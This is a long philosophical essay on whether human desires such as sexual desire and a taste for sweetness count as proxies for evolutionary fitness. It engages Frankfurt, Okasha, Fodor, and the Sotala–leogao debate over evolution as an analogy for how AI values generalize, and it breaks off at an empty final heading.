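Peter Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, describes someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes he didn't. If a terminal value is anything a person would want even if it led to nothing else, the cookie could be one for him. Yet he might protest that he doesn't value cookies at all.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied terms for this conflict in a 1971 paper, summarized in Pomona College course notes. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a cookie, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, but not want the craving to make him take the drug, in which case he has a second-order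 desire without the corresponding volition.

Frankfurt describes three addicts. The unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving, the "wanton" addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on, and the willing addict is delighted with his condition. If all three want the drug for itself and not just to end withdrawal, then the drug is a terminal value for each of them, including the unwilling addict, who wants to be rid of the craving. A person can therefore have a terminal value without endorsing it.

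The wish not to want something is often instrumental, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that second-order desires typically are. The sleepless neighbour wants not to act on her urge to yell because yelling might get rocks thrown through her window. The man with the cookie may want to lose his craving only for the sake of his health. If cookies became harmless, he would probably still crave them but no longer wish he didn't.

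Scanlon points out in discussing Frankfurt that a desire may belong to a person because of its role in her life and its relation to her other desires, whether or not she freely adopted it. Desires that evolution gave us, such as the desire for sugar, may therefore be our own even though nobody chose them. The unwilling addict can say that the drug works through "a force other than his own", but the couple's desire for each other fits into their lives in a way that his craving does not fit into his.

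How long a desire lasts also matters. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on John and colleagues' theory of proxy failure, Ainslie (2024) proposes calling an addictive reward a hijacker only if the preference for it is temporary. He treats a goal as an objective that survives such preferences. Someone who plans in the morning to skip dessert, eats it at nine that night and regrets it at ten has a terminal desire at nine that conflicts with a more lasting goal. If dessert has hijacked him, it is by the standard of his own plans. Diet soda would not be a hijacker for someone who happily drinks it for thirty years, because that preference isn't temporary.

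### Appetite as a guide to health

Sometimes a desire is a proxy for something the person herself values. A woman might eat whatever she craves because she believes her cravings reflect what her body needs. She cares about her health but finds nutrition tables tedious, so she uses her appetite as a gauge. If she learned that her appetite had stopped tracking her needs, she would stop relying on it. For instance, if an illness left her with no appetite, she would eat on a schedule.

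Drinking diet soda can be a failure by this woman's own standards. If she, unlike the soda drinker who read the label, takes the pleasant taste as evidence that the drink is nourishing, she is making a mistake she would want to correct.

We also have to judge her craving separately from her policy of following it. The policy is instrumental, because she would give it up if it no longer served her health. But she might still crave sweet things for their own sake after giving it up, just as the man who wishes he did not want a cookie still wants one. Whether someone is using a taste for sweetness as a proxy depends on what she uses it for, so we cannot tell from the taste alone.

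An organism's biological goals aren't necessarily the person's own goals. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid!*, writes that an organism's "implicit goal is survival and health", and that manufacturers now sell products that raise dopamine at the expense of both. Buyers who also want to be healthy have reason to object, but that reason comes from their own wish for health. Likewise, the organism's implicit goal of survival doesn't show that a mountaineer who knowingly risks his life for a summit has misread his own goals.

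### Pleasure as the only end

Psychological hedonists hold that people intrinsically desire only pleasure. On this view, the woman wants the soda and its sweetness only for the good feeling they give her. The test seems at first to support this view, since she would probably stop wanting sweet things before long if they stopped giving her pleasure.

Korsgaard argues that something can be good only because it is pleasant without being a mere means to pleasure. A woman might give up chess if she stopped enjoying it, but that does not show that she had been playing to produce a sensation. She may want the game itself, with enjoyment as a condition of her wanting it.

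To tell whether someone wants a thing only for the pleasure it gives, we can ask whether she would accept the pleasure without the thing, since people will usually exchange a means for another that works as well. A chess player who would turn down a pill that gave her the same enjoyment does not want chess merely as a means to it. Parents are a clearer case. Suppose a parent must choose whether her child will thrive while she believes the child is miserable, or be miserable while she believes the child is thriving. Many parents would choose the first, even though they would feel much worse. A hedonist can reply that the parent is avoiding the pain she would feel at the moment of choosing the second. But choosing it would hardly hurt her if she did not already care about the child.

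Recent science also gives hedonism less support than the phrase "felt reward" suggests, because feeling and reward can occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which rats deprived of their dopamine-releasing reward systems could still enjoy tastes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire* summarises a theory Schroeder later developed with Nomy Arpaly, on which to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as rewarding. That can be a sweet taste or a friend's recovery, and need not be the feeling that follows. Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, gives pleasure a much larger role. He thinks a desire is a representation of an outcome with pleasure built into it. But even on this account, a person who wants to see a friend again need not be after the pleasure, which can be part of how she represents the reunion as worth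 having.

It is harder to tell whether sweetness is a terminal value than whether children are. The soda drinker experiences the taste and the enjoyment together, and she might well accept a pill that gave her the enjoyment alone. If so, enjoyment is her terminal value and sweetness is a means to it. Pinker seems undecided about whether people ultimately value things like these or the feelings they bring. He writes that people's goals are about "health and lovers and children and friends", but he ends the same article by saying that people pursue satisfying thoughts and feelings. The choice makes little difference to the dispute about proxies, because diet soda provides both the taste and the enjoyment, so the woman gets what she wants on either view.

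### Terminal for the person, proxy relative to selection

If "proxy" means only a past correlate of fitness that explains why a desire spread, sweetness can be both a proxy and a terminal value for the soda drinker. Whether it is a proxy depends on how tasting sweet things was related to her ancestors' reproduction, while whether it is a terminal value depends on how her desire for it is related to her other desires. She need not want sweetness as a means to reproducing, even if its past link to reproduction explains why she wants it.

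Pinker comes closest to defending this reading, though he does not put it in terms of proxies and terminal values. Like Tooby and Cosmides, he separates the reason a desire evolved from what its bearer wants. The linguist Derek Bickerton had written that birds mating outside the pair usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers try to avoid them. Pinker replies that the birds are trying to have sex, and that building this desire into them is how the genes make more genes. In *Is Science Killing The Soul*, a discussion with the biologist Richard Dawkins, he adds that parents who love their children are not calculating inclusive fitness at any level of the brain.

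However, Pinker calls people's goals "subgoals" of the genes' goal, which undermines his own distinction. A planner abandons a subgoal when it stops serving the main goal. If sex were the couple's subgoal in this sense, they would have lost interest in it when they started using contraception.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the strongest objection to explaining desires by an interest in spreading one's genes in *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998), a review of Pinker's *How the Mind Works*. He compares such explanations to conspiracy theories, because they explain what someone does by an interest she does not acknowledge. If Jones shreds files at midnight that would have incriminated him, we infer that he wanted to destroy evidence, because that motive would make sense of what he did. But many motives can make sense of the same act. Jones may carry an umbrella to keep dry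 or to return it to its owner. Similarly, an interest in spreading one's genes would make sense of caring for one's children, but so would an interest in the children. Fodor adds that not every motive can be instrumental, and asks why one's children should not be among the things one cares about for their own sakes.

Pinker can answer that he never attributed the interest to the parent, and Fodor anticipates this reply when he remarks that the conspiracy is supposed to belong to the genes. But Fodor also points to a passage where Pinker writes that you value a friend because the friend would have a stake in getting you out of trouble. This may be why friendship evolved, but as an account of why you value your friend, it mistakes an evolutionary benefit for a personal motive, which is the confusion Pinker set out to clear up. If he can make this mistake, calling desires proxies is likely to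 mislead other people too.

The evolutionary link between desires and fitness may also not help us predict behavior once we know what people want. Ainslie calls the connection between reward and adaptiveness "purely historic". He notes that birth control can increase people's welfare while reducing their number of offspring, and argues that within a lifetime reward has to shape stable goals, because selection is too slow. If we know that a couple want sex but not a baby, knowing that sex used to lead to babies doesn't help us predict what they will do.

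Carruthers would deny that the connection is merely historical. He argues that pleasure carries information about adaptive value, which explains its role in decisions and learning and means that it can be correct or incorrect. If he is right, the pleasure of diet soda may overstate the drink's adaptive value, much as an optical illusion misrepresents the length of a line. But the soda drinker doesn't want to know her drink's adaptive value the way people normally want to know a line's length. So even on Carruthers's theory, the error matters to her only if it deprives her of something else she wants.

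The view that a desire can be both a proxy for fitness and a terminal value therefore survives these objections, but it supports less than people often claim. A desire's evolutionary history may help a researcher guess what else humans will like before anyone has worked out the mechanism, but it does not make the drinker a cheat. The bank loses money if the family burns down the house that serves as its collateral. Selection could be cheated in the same way only if it were trying to get something.

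## Whether natural selection has an aim that desires could betray

Quintin Pope, who researches how people and AI systems acquire values, discussed evolution's "intent" in a comment under his post *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). A reader had asked why he put scare quotes around "misgeneralized" when he wrote about humans coming to like ice cream. Pope answered that their learning had worked as usual. When someone eats ice cream, circuitry that evolution built rewards her, and she becomes more likely to eat it again. He allowed that one can say evolution had an "intent" behind that circuitry, and that people today do not fulfil it. But he didn't think the intent mattered, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose what a system learns from and which actions to reward.

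Pope doesn't deny the intent, only that it tells us much about AI. A stronger argument against the proxy claim does deny it:

1. A desire is a proxy, and satisfying it without its target is a betrayal, only if someone or something holds the target.
2. Natural selection holds no target, since it has no representations, preferences or foresight.
3. So human desires are not proxies for fitness, and people who satisfy them without reproducing betray nothing.

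The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise makes two claims, one about proxies and one about betrayal. Pernu's objection that failure depends on what somebody wants would support both. The claims need to be tested separately, because something can fall short of a standard without betraying anyone.

### Failure without a designer

Nobody designed the heart, but it can still malfunction. A cardiologist can say that a heart has failed when its chambers quiver and stop pumping blood, without believing that anyone meant it to pump. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied functions to natural selection. On their accounts, a trait's selected-effect function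 is the effect that explains why selection favoured the trait. Hearts that pumped kept our ancestors alive to breed, so pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that can't pump is defective.

This refutes the part of the first premise about proxies. Sexual desire spread because it led to offspring, so producing offspring is one of its functions. Sex is then a proxy for offspring in the sense that the two were correlated in the past, and this correlation explains why the desire exists. Sex can be a proxy in this sense without anyone aiming at offspring.

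A function is still much less than a purpose. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. He also discusses an example from Wright that resembles the diet soda case. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light show that this keeps the light around them roughly constant, which Wright calls the goal of the behaviour. Wright thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. In either case, plankton that kept their light constant did better because light was correlated with oxygen or safety. Under a laboratory lamp, that correlation may no longer hold, but the plankton will follow the light anyway.

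### Malfunctions and missing conditions

A trait can fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. Millikan distinguishes a device's proper function from its normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions needed to explain how ancestral devices of that kind performed the function. Normal conditions can be rare. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one.

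For example, a swimmer trapped under water can't get oxygen because she has no air, but nothing is wrong with her lungs before she inhales any water. A man with emphysema may be short of oxygen even in fresh air because his lungs are damaged. Both are short of oxygen because something that breathing requires is missing or broken, but only his lungs malfunction.

A couple using a condom are like the swimmer in this respect. Their desire arises normally and moves them to have sex, but the condom removes one normal condition for producing offspring, which is that sperm can reach the egg. Their desire is still working even though they did this on purpose, just as a woman who holds her breath still has healthy lungs. Sexual desire would malfunction if, say, a pituitary tumour suppressed it, even if the couple then had children by following a fertility calendar.

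Diet soda is a harder case because taste carries information. The receptor isn't broken when it responds to a sweetener as it does to sugar, but the signal may still be false. Philosophers have debated a similar question about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly insects, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it. Millikan holds that the frog's visual signal is about food, so it is wrong about the pellet. Neander holds that the signal is about small, dark, moving things, so it is right, and the frog goes hungry because the pellet isn't an insect. Applied to soda, Millikan's approach suggests that the sweet taste misrepresents the drink as a source of energy, while Neander's suggests that it correctly represents a certain kind of molecule.

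Okasha gives a reason to doubt that biology alone can settle which effect of a behaviour is its function. If one effect leads to another that raises fitness, then the first raises fitness too, so choosing one of them as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Sexual desire leads to sex, sex to conception, and conception to a child. Two biologists could agree about everything that happened to the couple with the condom and to their ancestors, but disagree about whether the couple fulfil the function of their desire, because one calls sex the function and the other calls conception the function.

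The weak proxy claim still holds, but only if we choose an effect that comes later than sex, because if we choose sex itself, the proxy and the target are the same.

### Organisms as agents, and selection as one

The second premise of the no-intent argument is that selection has no target. Okasha agrees that the process of evolution is not goal-directed, although it produces organisms that are. He describes two marks of goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1977, plasticity and persistence. A plastic system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. A persistent system stays on course when disturbed by adjusting internally. The body shows both when it keeps the water content of blood at about 90 per cent.

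Selection may look similar for a while. *Fodor's Folly* (2007), a commentary on an essay by Jerry Fodor, describes the long study of Galápagos finches by the zoologist Peter Grant and his colleagues. In droughts, birds with bigger and stronger beaks survive better because large, tough seeds become relatively more abundant. When the climate changes again, different beaks may do better. Beaks therefore change with the available seeds, and no particular beak is the goal. Nothing in the process compares the present beak with a desired one and corrects the difference. Nagel had to add a condition to his account to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Selection seems more like the marble than like the regulation of blood.

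Someone who says that evolution "wanted" offspring can accept all this and reply that evolution only acts as if it had that goal. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when biologists may talk this way. According to a review by the philosopher Robert Wilson, Okasha separates two practices. One treats the products of selection as agents, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. The other treats selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best traits. Okasha thinks the first practice is often justified and the second often leads to confusion.

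Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, because it has so often led people to believe that evolution is moving toward a goal. He notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice. Darwin also had doubts about it. He wrote in *The Origin of Species* that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinizing" every variation, but *Fodor's Folly* records that he later added "It may metaphorically be said".

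The standard description of contraception treats natural selection as an agent. A commenter on Pope's post does the same, explaining the ice cream example by imagining "you-as-evolution". In this scenario, you know what you want your creatures to pursue, but you can communicate it only through examples, and the examples don't exclude ice cream. This explains clearly why examples can fail to convey an intention, but it assumes that evolution has one, which the no-intent argument disputes.

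### What as-if goals require

For Okasha, an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. His example is worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist may say that the bee wants the queen's offspring raised instead, although its nervous system is too simple for such a desire. This is harmless as long as everyone understands that "wants" refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function, not its immediate cause.

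This way of talking nevertheless commits the biologist to a claim that can be false. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. These males make far fewer viable sperm, and all their offspring are daughters. Suppose such a male has 80 offspring and an ordinary male has 100. All 80 daughters inherit the first male's X, but only the ordinary male's 50 daughters inherit his. The destructive chromosome therefore spreads even though its carriers have fewer offspring. A biologist who thought of the fly as pursuing offspring would not understand this trait.

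The example also counts against saying that evolution wants offspring, since selection here favours a trait that reduces their number. Wilson reports Okasha's more general conclusion that no theoretical argument shows that natural selection maximises fitness. Biologists have to find out case by case whether a trait is well adapted.

The biologist Andy Gardner is more enthusiastic about treating organisms as agents. He argues (Gardner 2019) that people are much better at solving logical problems when the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think of organisms this way will notice patterns they might miss if they considered only genotype frequencies. Veit reports that Gardner also takes a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher to show that the individual organism is the agent and that its agenda is to maximise its fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner had read his own agenda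 into Fisher. Even if Gardner is right about how biologists reason, that gives them a reason to talk about what a cactus is trying to do, but it doesn't follow that anything is at stake for the cactus.

The same limit applies to people. *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, explains that as-if talk leaves open whether an organism really has the attributes of an agent. A biologist can say that a couple have the as-if goal of leaving descendants, which may help explain why they feel sexual desire. But since people don't aim at fitness, this as-if goal is a bad guide to whether they will use a condom. The as-if goal is useful for bees partly because they have no real wishes we could ask about, whereas the couple can tell us what they want.

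Wilson also doubts that unity of purpose can tell us firmly when to stop treating something as an agent. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, prevent the plant from making pollen. Okasha says we can regard this male sterility as a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we couldn't say instead that the plant tolerates what its genes are doing. Someone could likewise say that the couple's bodies tolerate contraception. If we can describe the couple as either betraying an as-if goal or revising it, and no observation favours either description, then we haven't discovered that they are betraying it.

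### Genes as the injured party

Perhaps the couple betray their genes. Treating genes as agents can help explain behaviour that looks odd from the organism's point of view. Wilson describes red fire ants whose workers behead queens that carry two copies of a rival version of a gene called Gp-9, probably recognising them by smell. A biologist can explain this by treating the workers' own version of the gene as if it had the goal of eliminating its rival. Okasha accepts that genes don't show flexible or goal-directed behaviour, so any case for treating them as agents has to rest on adaptations that benefit a gene. Wilson isn't sure that explaining the ants' behaviour requires treating genes as agents even in this sense, because it is whole ants that detect and kill the queens.

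Even if we accept the metaphor, "the genes" have no common as-if goal for a couple to betray. In a passage that Wilson quotes, Okasha describes a gene's purpose as being to "outcompete its alleles", meaning the other versions of the same gene. Suppose 60 per cent of the copies in a population are version A and 40 per cent are version B, and every couple then has half as many children as before. Apart from chance, the proportions stay the same, so neither version gains on the other. If contraception is more common among carriers of A, A's share falls and B's rises by the same amount, so contraception can't defeat both versions at once unless the population dies out.

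### Dennett's intentional stance

The second premise relies on a sharp distinction between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them. In Okasha's summary, the philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is such a distinction. He thinks we should ask only whether it is useful to take the intentional stance towards something, which means explaining and predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If he is right, we can't dismiss selection's goals just by observing that selection has no mind.

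Okasha thinks there are clear cases on either side, even though Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line. *Portia* spiders, for example, take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They appear to study the route first, as if planning it, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. A researcher who explained the detour by the spider's plans would misunderstand how it finds its way.

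Selection also differs in important ways from an agent with a goal. An agent who wanted pigs to fly could put up with many generations of clumsy, half-rebuilt pigs. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, October 2007), Fodor points out that natural selection can't do this. It works by small, cumulative changes, and a lineage well on the way to being pigs can't go back and add feathers. Similarly, an agent who wanted descendants and foresaw condoms might have prepared for them, whereas selection can respond only once condoms have affected who has children.

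The intentional stance is therefore least useful for selection where a goal would require looking ahead. This matters because betraying someone usually means failing to do what they were relying on you to do. Selection favoured a desire that had already led to offspring, without relying on people to go on having sex without condoms.

### Fodor's objection about correlated traits

The same essay by Fodor contains an objection that threatens even the weak sense of "proxy". If there is no fact about what a trait was selected for, desires have no selected-effect functions, and it isn't true that sweetness was selected for its link to calories.

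Fodor begins with an example from a 1979 paper by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The builders of St Mark's in Venice wanted arches to hold up the dome, and the arches left roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. Artists decorated the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the arches were there to make room for the decoration. Fodor argues that the spandrels count as the by-product only because somebody had the dome in mind. He asks whether cathedrals that grew in the wild would have been selected for their arches or for their spandrels. He raises the same problem about polar bears, which might have been selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The two went together, and he knows of no theory of selection that can separate them.

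*Fodor's Folly* replies that engineers tested the arches by their effects, and asks how many churches fell down before the design was right. The spandrels were cheap additions that did nothing for the arches. The engineers didn't need to have the right idea in mind for this reply to work, because the arches would have held up the dome even if everyone involved had believed the spandrels were holding it up.

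The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy. Balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves, each with smaller holes than the one above. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through a hole. The toy needs no aim for this to be true. In the same way, a taste for sweet fruit spread because the fruit fed people, and its red colour made no difference.

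Fodor contrasts natural selection with breeding, where he thinks we can find out which traits breeders select for by asking them. But a breeder can be mistaken. Suppose she tries to breed clever dogs by keeping the ones that solve puzzles with a biscuit inside, and the dogs that succeed are the greediest. She will tell us she is breeding for intelligence, but she will get greedy dogs. Although her intention explains why she set up the puzzles, it doesn't determine which trait affected which dogs had puppies.

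The same reasoning applies to the polar bears. White fur helps a bear hunt because it makes the bear hard to see against snow. On dark ground the same fur would make the bear conspicuous, so the fur helps by matching the surroundings. Fodor could object that if no ancestral bear lived on dark ground, selection could not have favored matching the surroundings over being white. But the explanation doesn't require that it did. Biologists make the comparison with dark ground to find out how the fur helped, and it helped in that way whether or not anyone made the comparison.

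*Fodor's Folly* also favors dropping the phrase "selected for" because it suggests premeditation. That seems unnecessary if the phrase means only that a feature made a causal difference to survival or reproduction. With that meaning, Fodor's objection fails in the case of calories and redness.

This objection has more force against the claim that evolution wanted children and not sex. Both made a causal difference, since our ancestors had children by having sex. If sex mattered only because it led to conception, then conception mattered only because it could lead to a surviving child, and a surviving child mattered because she might have children of her own. An engineer who had installed sexual desire could tell us which of these results she wanted, but selection has no such preference, so we can't single out one of them as its aim.

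### What a function asks of a person

The no-intent argument is right that contraception betrays nobody just by separating sex from reproduction, because natural selection can't trust anyone or suffer a loss. A treasurer who spends a club's money on a holiday betrays the members because they trusted her with it. If there were no members and the money were her own, she would betray nobody. A person can betray a partner by secretly using contraception, but then the injured party is the partner.

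Sex can be called a proxy for offspring in the sense that the two were correlated in the past, even if there is no one to betray. The no-intent argument is therefore right that desires can't betray natural selection, but wrong that they can't be proxies, at least in this weak sense.

Even if sexual desire is for producing children, a couple who never want any are not necessarily misusing it. The word "for" can suggest that they are, because we also use it for purposes that people have adopted. Okasha points out that we can usually restate the goal of a behaviour as the organism's goal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then reaching a warmer place is the swallow's goal. We can't always restate a function as the organism's goal.

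His example of a parasite shows the difference. A liver fluke can make an ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, which helps the fluke complete its life cycle. If the ant understood the biology, it would know why it climbed, but that wouldn't give it a reason to climb. A desire that helped our ancestors may be more welcome than a parasite, but its history doesn't give us a reason to serve its function either. Even if a man's temper evolved because it drove away rivals, he may still prefer to be calm.

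The heart's function helps explain how people can look after their hearts, but it isn't the reason they should. A patient who could live just as well with a mechanical pump would have no further reason to keep her own heart beating, even though its function would still be to pump blood.

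## Whether fitness is what desires were selected for

Even if natural selection, which is not an agent, behaves as if it had a goal, anyone who calls sexual desire a failed proxy has to say what that goal is. Most writers say it is inclusive fitness. Kaj Sotala disagrees in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness is a measure of how strongly it favours them, not its target.

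### The breeder's moths

Sotala imagines owning 100 peppered moths and wanting lighter ones. For simplicity, he assumes that a single gene, with a light and a dark version, determines their colour. Each moth carries two copies of the gene, and 60 per cent of all the copies are light. He breeds the moths that look light enough to him: all those with two light copies, 75 per cent of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

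| Genotype | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light version now makes up 5,400 of 8,000 copies, so its frequency has risen from 0.60 to 0.675. Sotala calculates each version's fitness by dividing the number of copies it passed on by the number it started with. The light version went from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

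The average fitness over all copies is 40. If the moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same rules, it will rise to about 41.9 in the next generation, because more moths will look light enough to breed. The breeder only wants light moths, though an observer might conclude that he is trying to raise their fitness. If he had wanted dark moths and reversed his rules, the dark version would have had a fitness of 42.5 and the light version 30. Whichever version he selects for ends up with the higher fitness, so we can't tell what he wanted from the fact that the winning version was fitter.

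Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the moths they can see. The arithmetic stays the same, and he thinks it is still more informative to say that selection favoured a colour, or a match with the surroundings, than to say it favoured fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this view some scholarly support. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. That doesn't settle what the target is, though, because a race would still favour fast runners if its rules didn't use the word "speed".

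### Traits that fall out of favour

Sotala's main supporting point is that selection favours different traits at different times. In England, pale moths were once the norm because they were hard to see. When factories blackened the cities, dark moths spread because they were now harder to see, and when the air cleared, pale moths became the norm again. Sotala describes the traits that selection favours as, in an important sense, chosen at random.

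The commenter leogao replies that the traits are "not drawn from a hat". The breeder could draw lots to choose between light and dark moths, then decide which ones bred. In the wild, the soot comes first, and dark moths spread because it makes them more likely to survive and reproduce. Leogao concludes that survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour.

Another commenter on the post thinks the two sides are partly describing the same process in different words. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one. We could also say it favoured the rule "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" all along, and some animals follow such a rule. In principle, we could expand "fitness" into an enormous rule covering every environment. Selection always acts on whatever coincides with reproductive success at the time, so it cannot favour fitness without favouring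 particular traits.

If both descriptions fit, we can ask which one predicts more, since that is how we judge as-if goals. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, discusses a simplified version of R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Some parents have only sons and others only daughters, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and mating is random. Suppose a generation has 60 males and 40 females, who produce 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. Parents of daughters therefore get more grandchildren, and selection favours having daughters. If females later outnumber males, it favours having sons. We could predict each reversal by counting grandchildren, while a list of favoured traits would only record it.

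Sotala also points out that selection can lower a population's average fitness. Biologists expect selection to raise it, other things being equal, because of Fisher's fundamental theorem, but this can fail when a trait's advantage depends on how common the trait is. His example starts with bushes that bear a lot of fruit. Some evolve trunks and become trees, which shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. Suppose a bush among bushes leaves 100 seedlings, while the first tree leaves 120. Once all the plants are trees, they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit, so each leaves only 70, while a bush among them would leave 40.

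Average fitness has fallen from 100 to 70, so selection doesn't always increase it. But trees did better than bushes at both stages, by at most 120 to 100 when trees were rare and by 70 to 40 when they were common. The example is therefore consistent with the claim that selection favours whatever reproduces better than its rivals.

Leogao compares changing traits to changing tactics in AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. A tactic may beat weak opponents early in training and stop working once opponents learn to defend against it, although training rewards winning throughout. Sotala answers that evolution sometimes reverses itself completely. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals and an antidote that protects them from it. When only immune bacteria are left, the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make just the antidote take over. Then the antidote wastes energy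 too, and bacteria that make neither take over. A newcomer that makes both can then kill them all, and the cycle begins again. Sotala likens this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

His comparison seems mistaken, because making the toxin is a tactic, like an opening in a game that works only until opponents have studied it. The bacteria that stopped making the toxin left more descendants as a result, so selection favored reproduction throughout.

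### The trait and its effect

Part of this disagreement comes from the phrase "selected for", which can refer to a trait or to its effect. Among moths in sooty cities, for example, selection favoured dark colour (a trait) because it hid them from birds (an effect). Sotala uses the phrase for traits, while his critics use it for effects. They can both be right about sexual desire, which selection favoured because it led to offspring.

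Philosophers of biology have a related dispute about how to define natural selection. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* compares two families of definitions. On a trait-centred definition, selection occurs when differences in a trait cause differences in reproductive success, whereas a fitness-centred definition requires differences in fitness, meaning an organism's overall ability to survive and reproduce.

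Jeler tests these definitions with an example that Sober published in 1984. A population contains two types, A, which is more vulnerable to disease, and B, which is more vulnerable to predators. Disease kills 30 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B, while predators kill 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B. Sixty of every 100 survive in each type, so the types are equally fit if they are otherwise alike. A fitness-centred definition implies that no selection is occurring, but disease plainly selects against A and predators against B. Jeler concludes that trait-centred definitions are better.

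This helps Sotala by showing that selection can act on traits without any difference in overall fitness. But even trait-centred definitions refer to reproductive success. If a mark on a moth's wing doesn't affect whether the moth survives or reproduces, selection doesn't act on the mark, however much it varies. So reproduction still determines which traits belong on Sotala's list.

### Wanting what selection favoured

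Sotala applies his view to human desires and concludes that there is little divergence to explain. He argues that a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because babies die without care. Selection gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to care for children, each for its own sake, along with desires for other things, such as making art. It also gave them ways of weighing these desires according to circumstances. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, so Sotala thinks that people who choose to have few children may be weighing the same desires much as their ancestors did. A couple who decide against children because they care more about other things are still acting on desires that selection favoured.

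One commenter asks what could count against this view. Evolution selected him to have two eyeballs, he writes, and he has two eyeballs. If we define the target as whatever traits spread, people's traits will match it automatically. Another commenter offers a prediction that could have failed. An anthropologist 100,000 years ago might have expected empathy, parental care and revenge to survive great cultural changes, and would have been right. But this prediction is about which desires people have, so its success doesn't show whether those desires still have the effects for which selection favoured them.

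Leogao agrees that people have roughly the desires their ancestors had, but objects that the same desires can have very different effects in a new environment. Some drives, such as the one to breathe, come with a fixed action. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are more abstract, and people have to work out how to act on them. For most of history, nobody could have eradicated a disease. When people learned enough to try, they manufactured vaccines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. Someone who watched only their behaviour might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a new drive.

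Sotala replies that ancient people would have understood the motive, and might well cheer if told about people who used powerful magic to end a disease. He is probably right, but leogao had already granted that the motive was old. Similarly, the desire that a couple using contraception feel for each other would be entirely familiar to a forager, although its usual consequence is missing.

A further reply concerns sperm donation. Some donors have hundreds of children, and a commenter calculates that an ordinary man could increase his fitness by more than 10,000 per cent by donating, with less effort than he might put into a video game, yet hardly any men do. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them. This explains well why men don't donate, but it also supports the commenter's point, because it shows how men can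 have little desire to do something that would greatly increase their fitness.

In his exchange with leogao, Sotala concedes a weak version of the argument he was criticising. He agrees that people still act on desires that selection favoured for raising fitness, even though those desires now affect fitness very differently, so the "intent" behind a desire doesn't control what it leads to in new conditions. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what evolution originally selected for, and that we should expect an equally drastic change in AI. Leogao answers that the argument about AI needs only the weak version. Sotala's concession is also enough for human desires to count as proxies in the historical sense, which requires only that a desire can outlast its link to the fitness benefit that explains it.

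### Existence as the target

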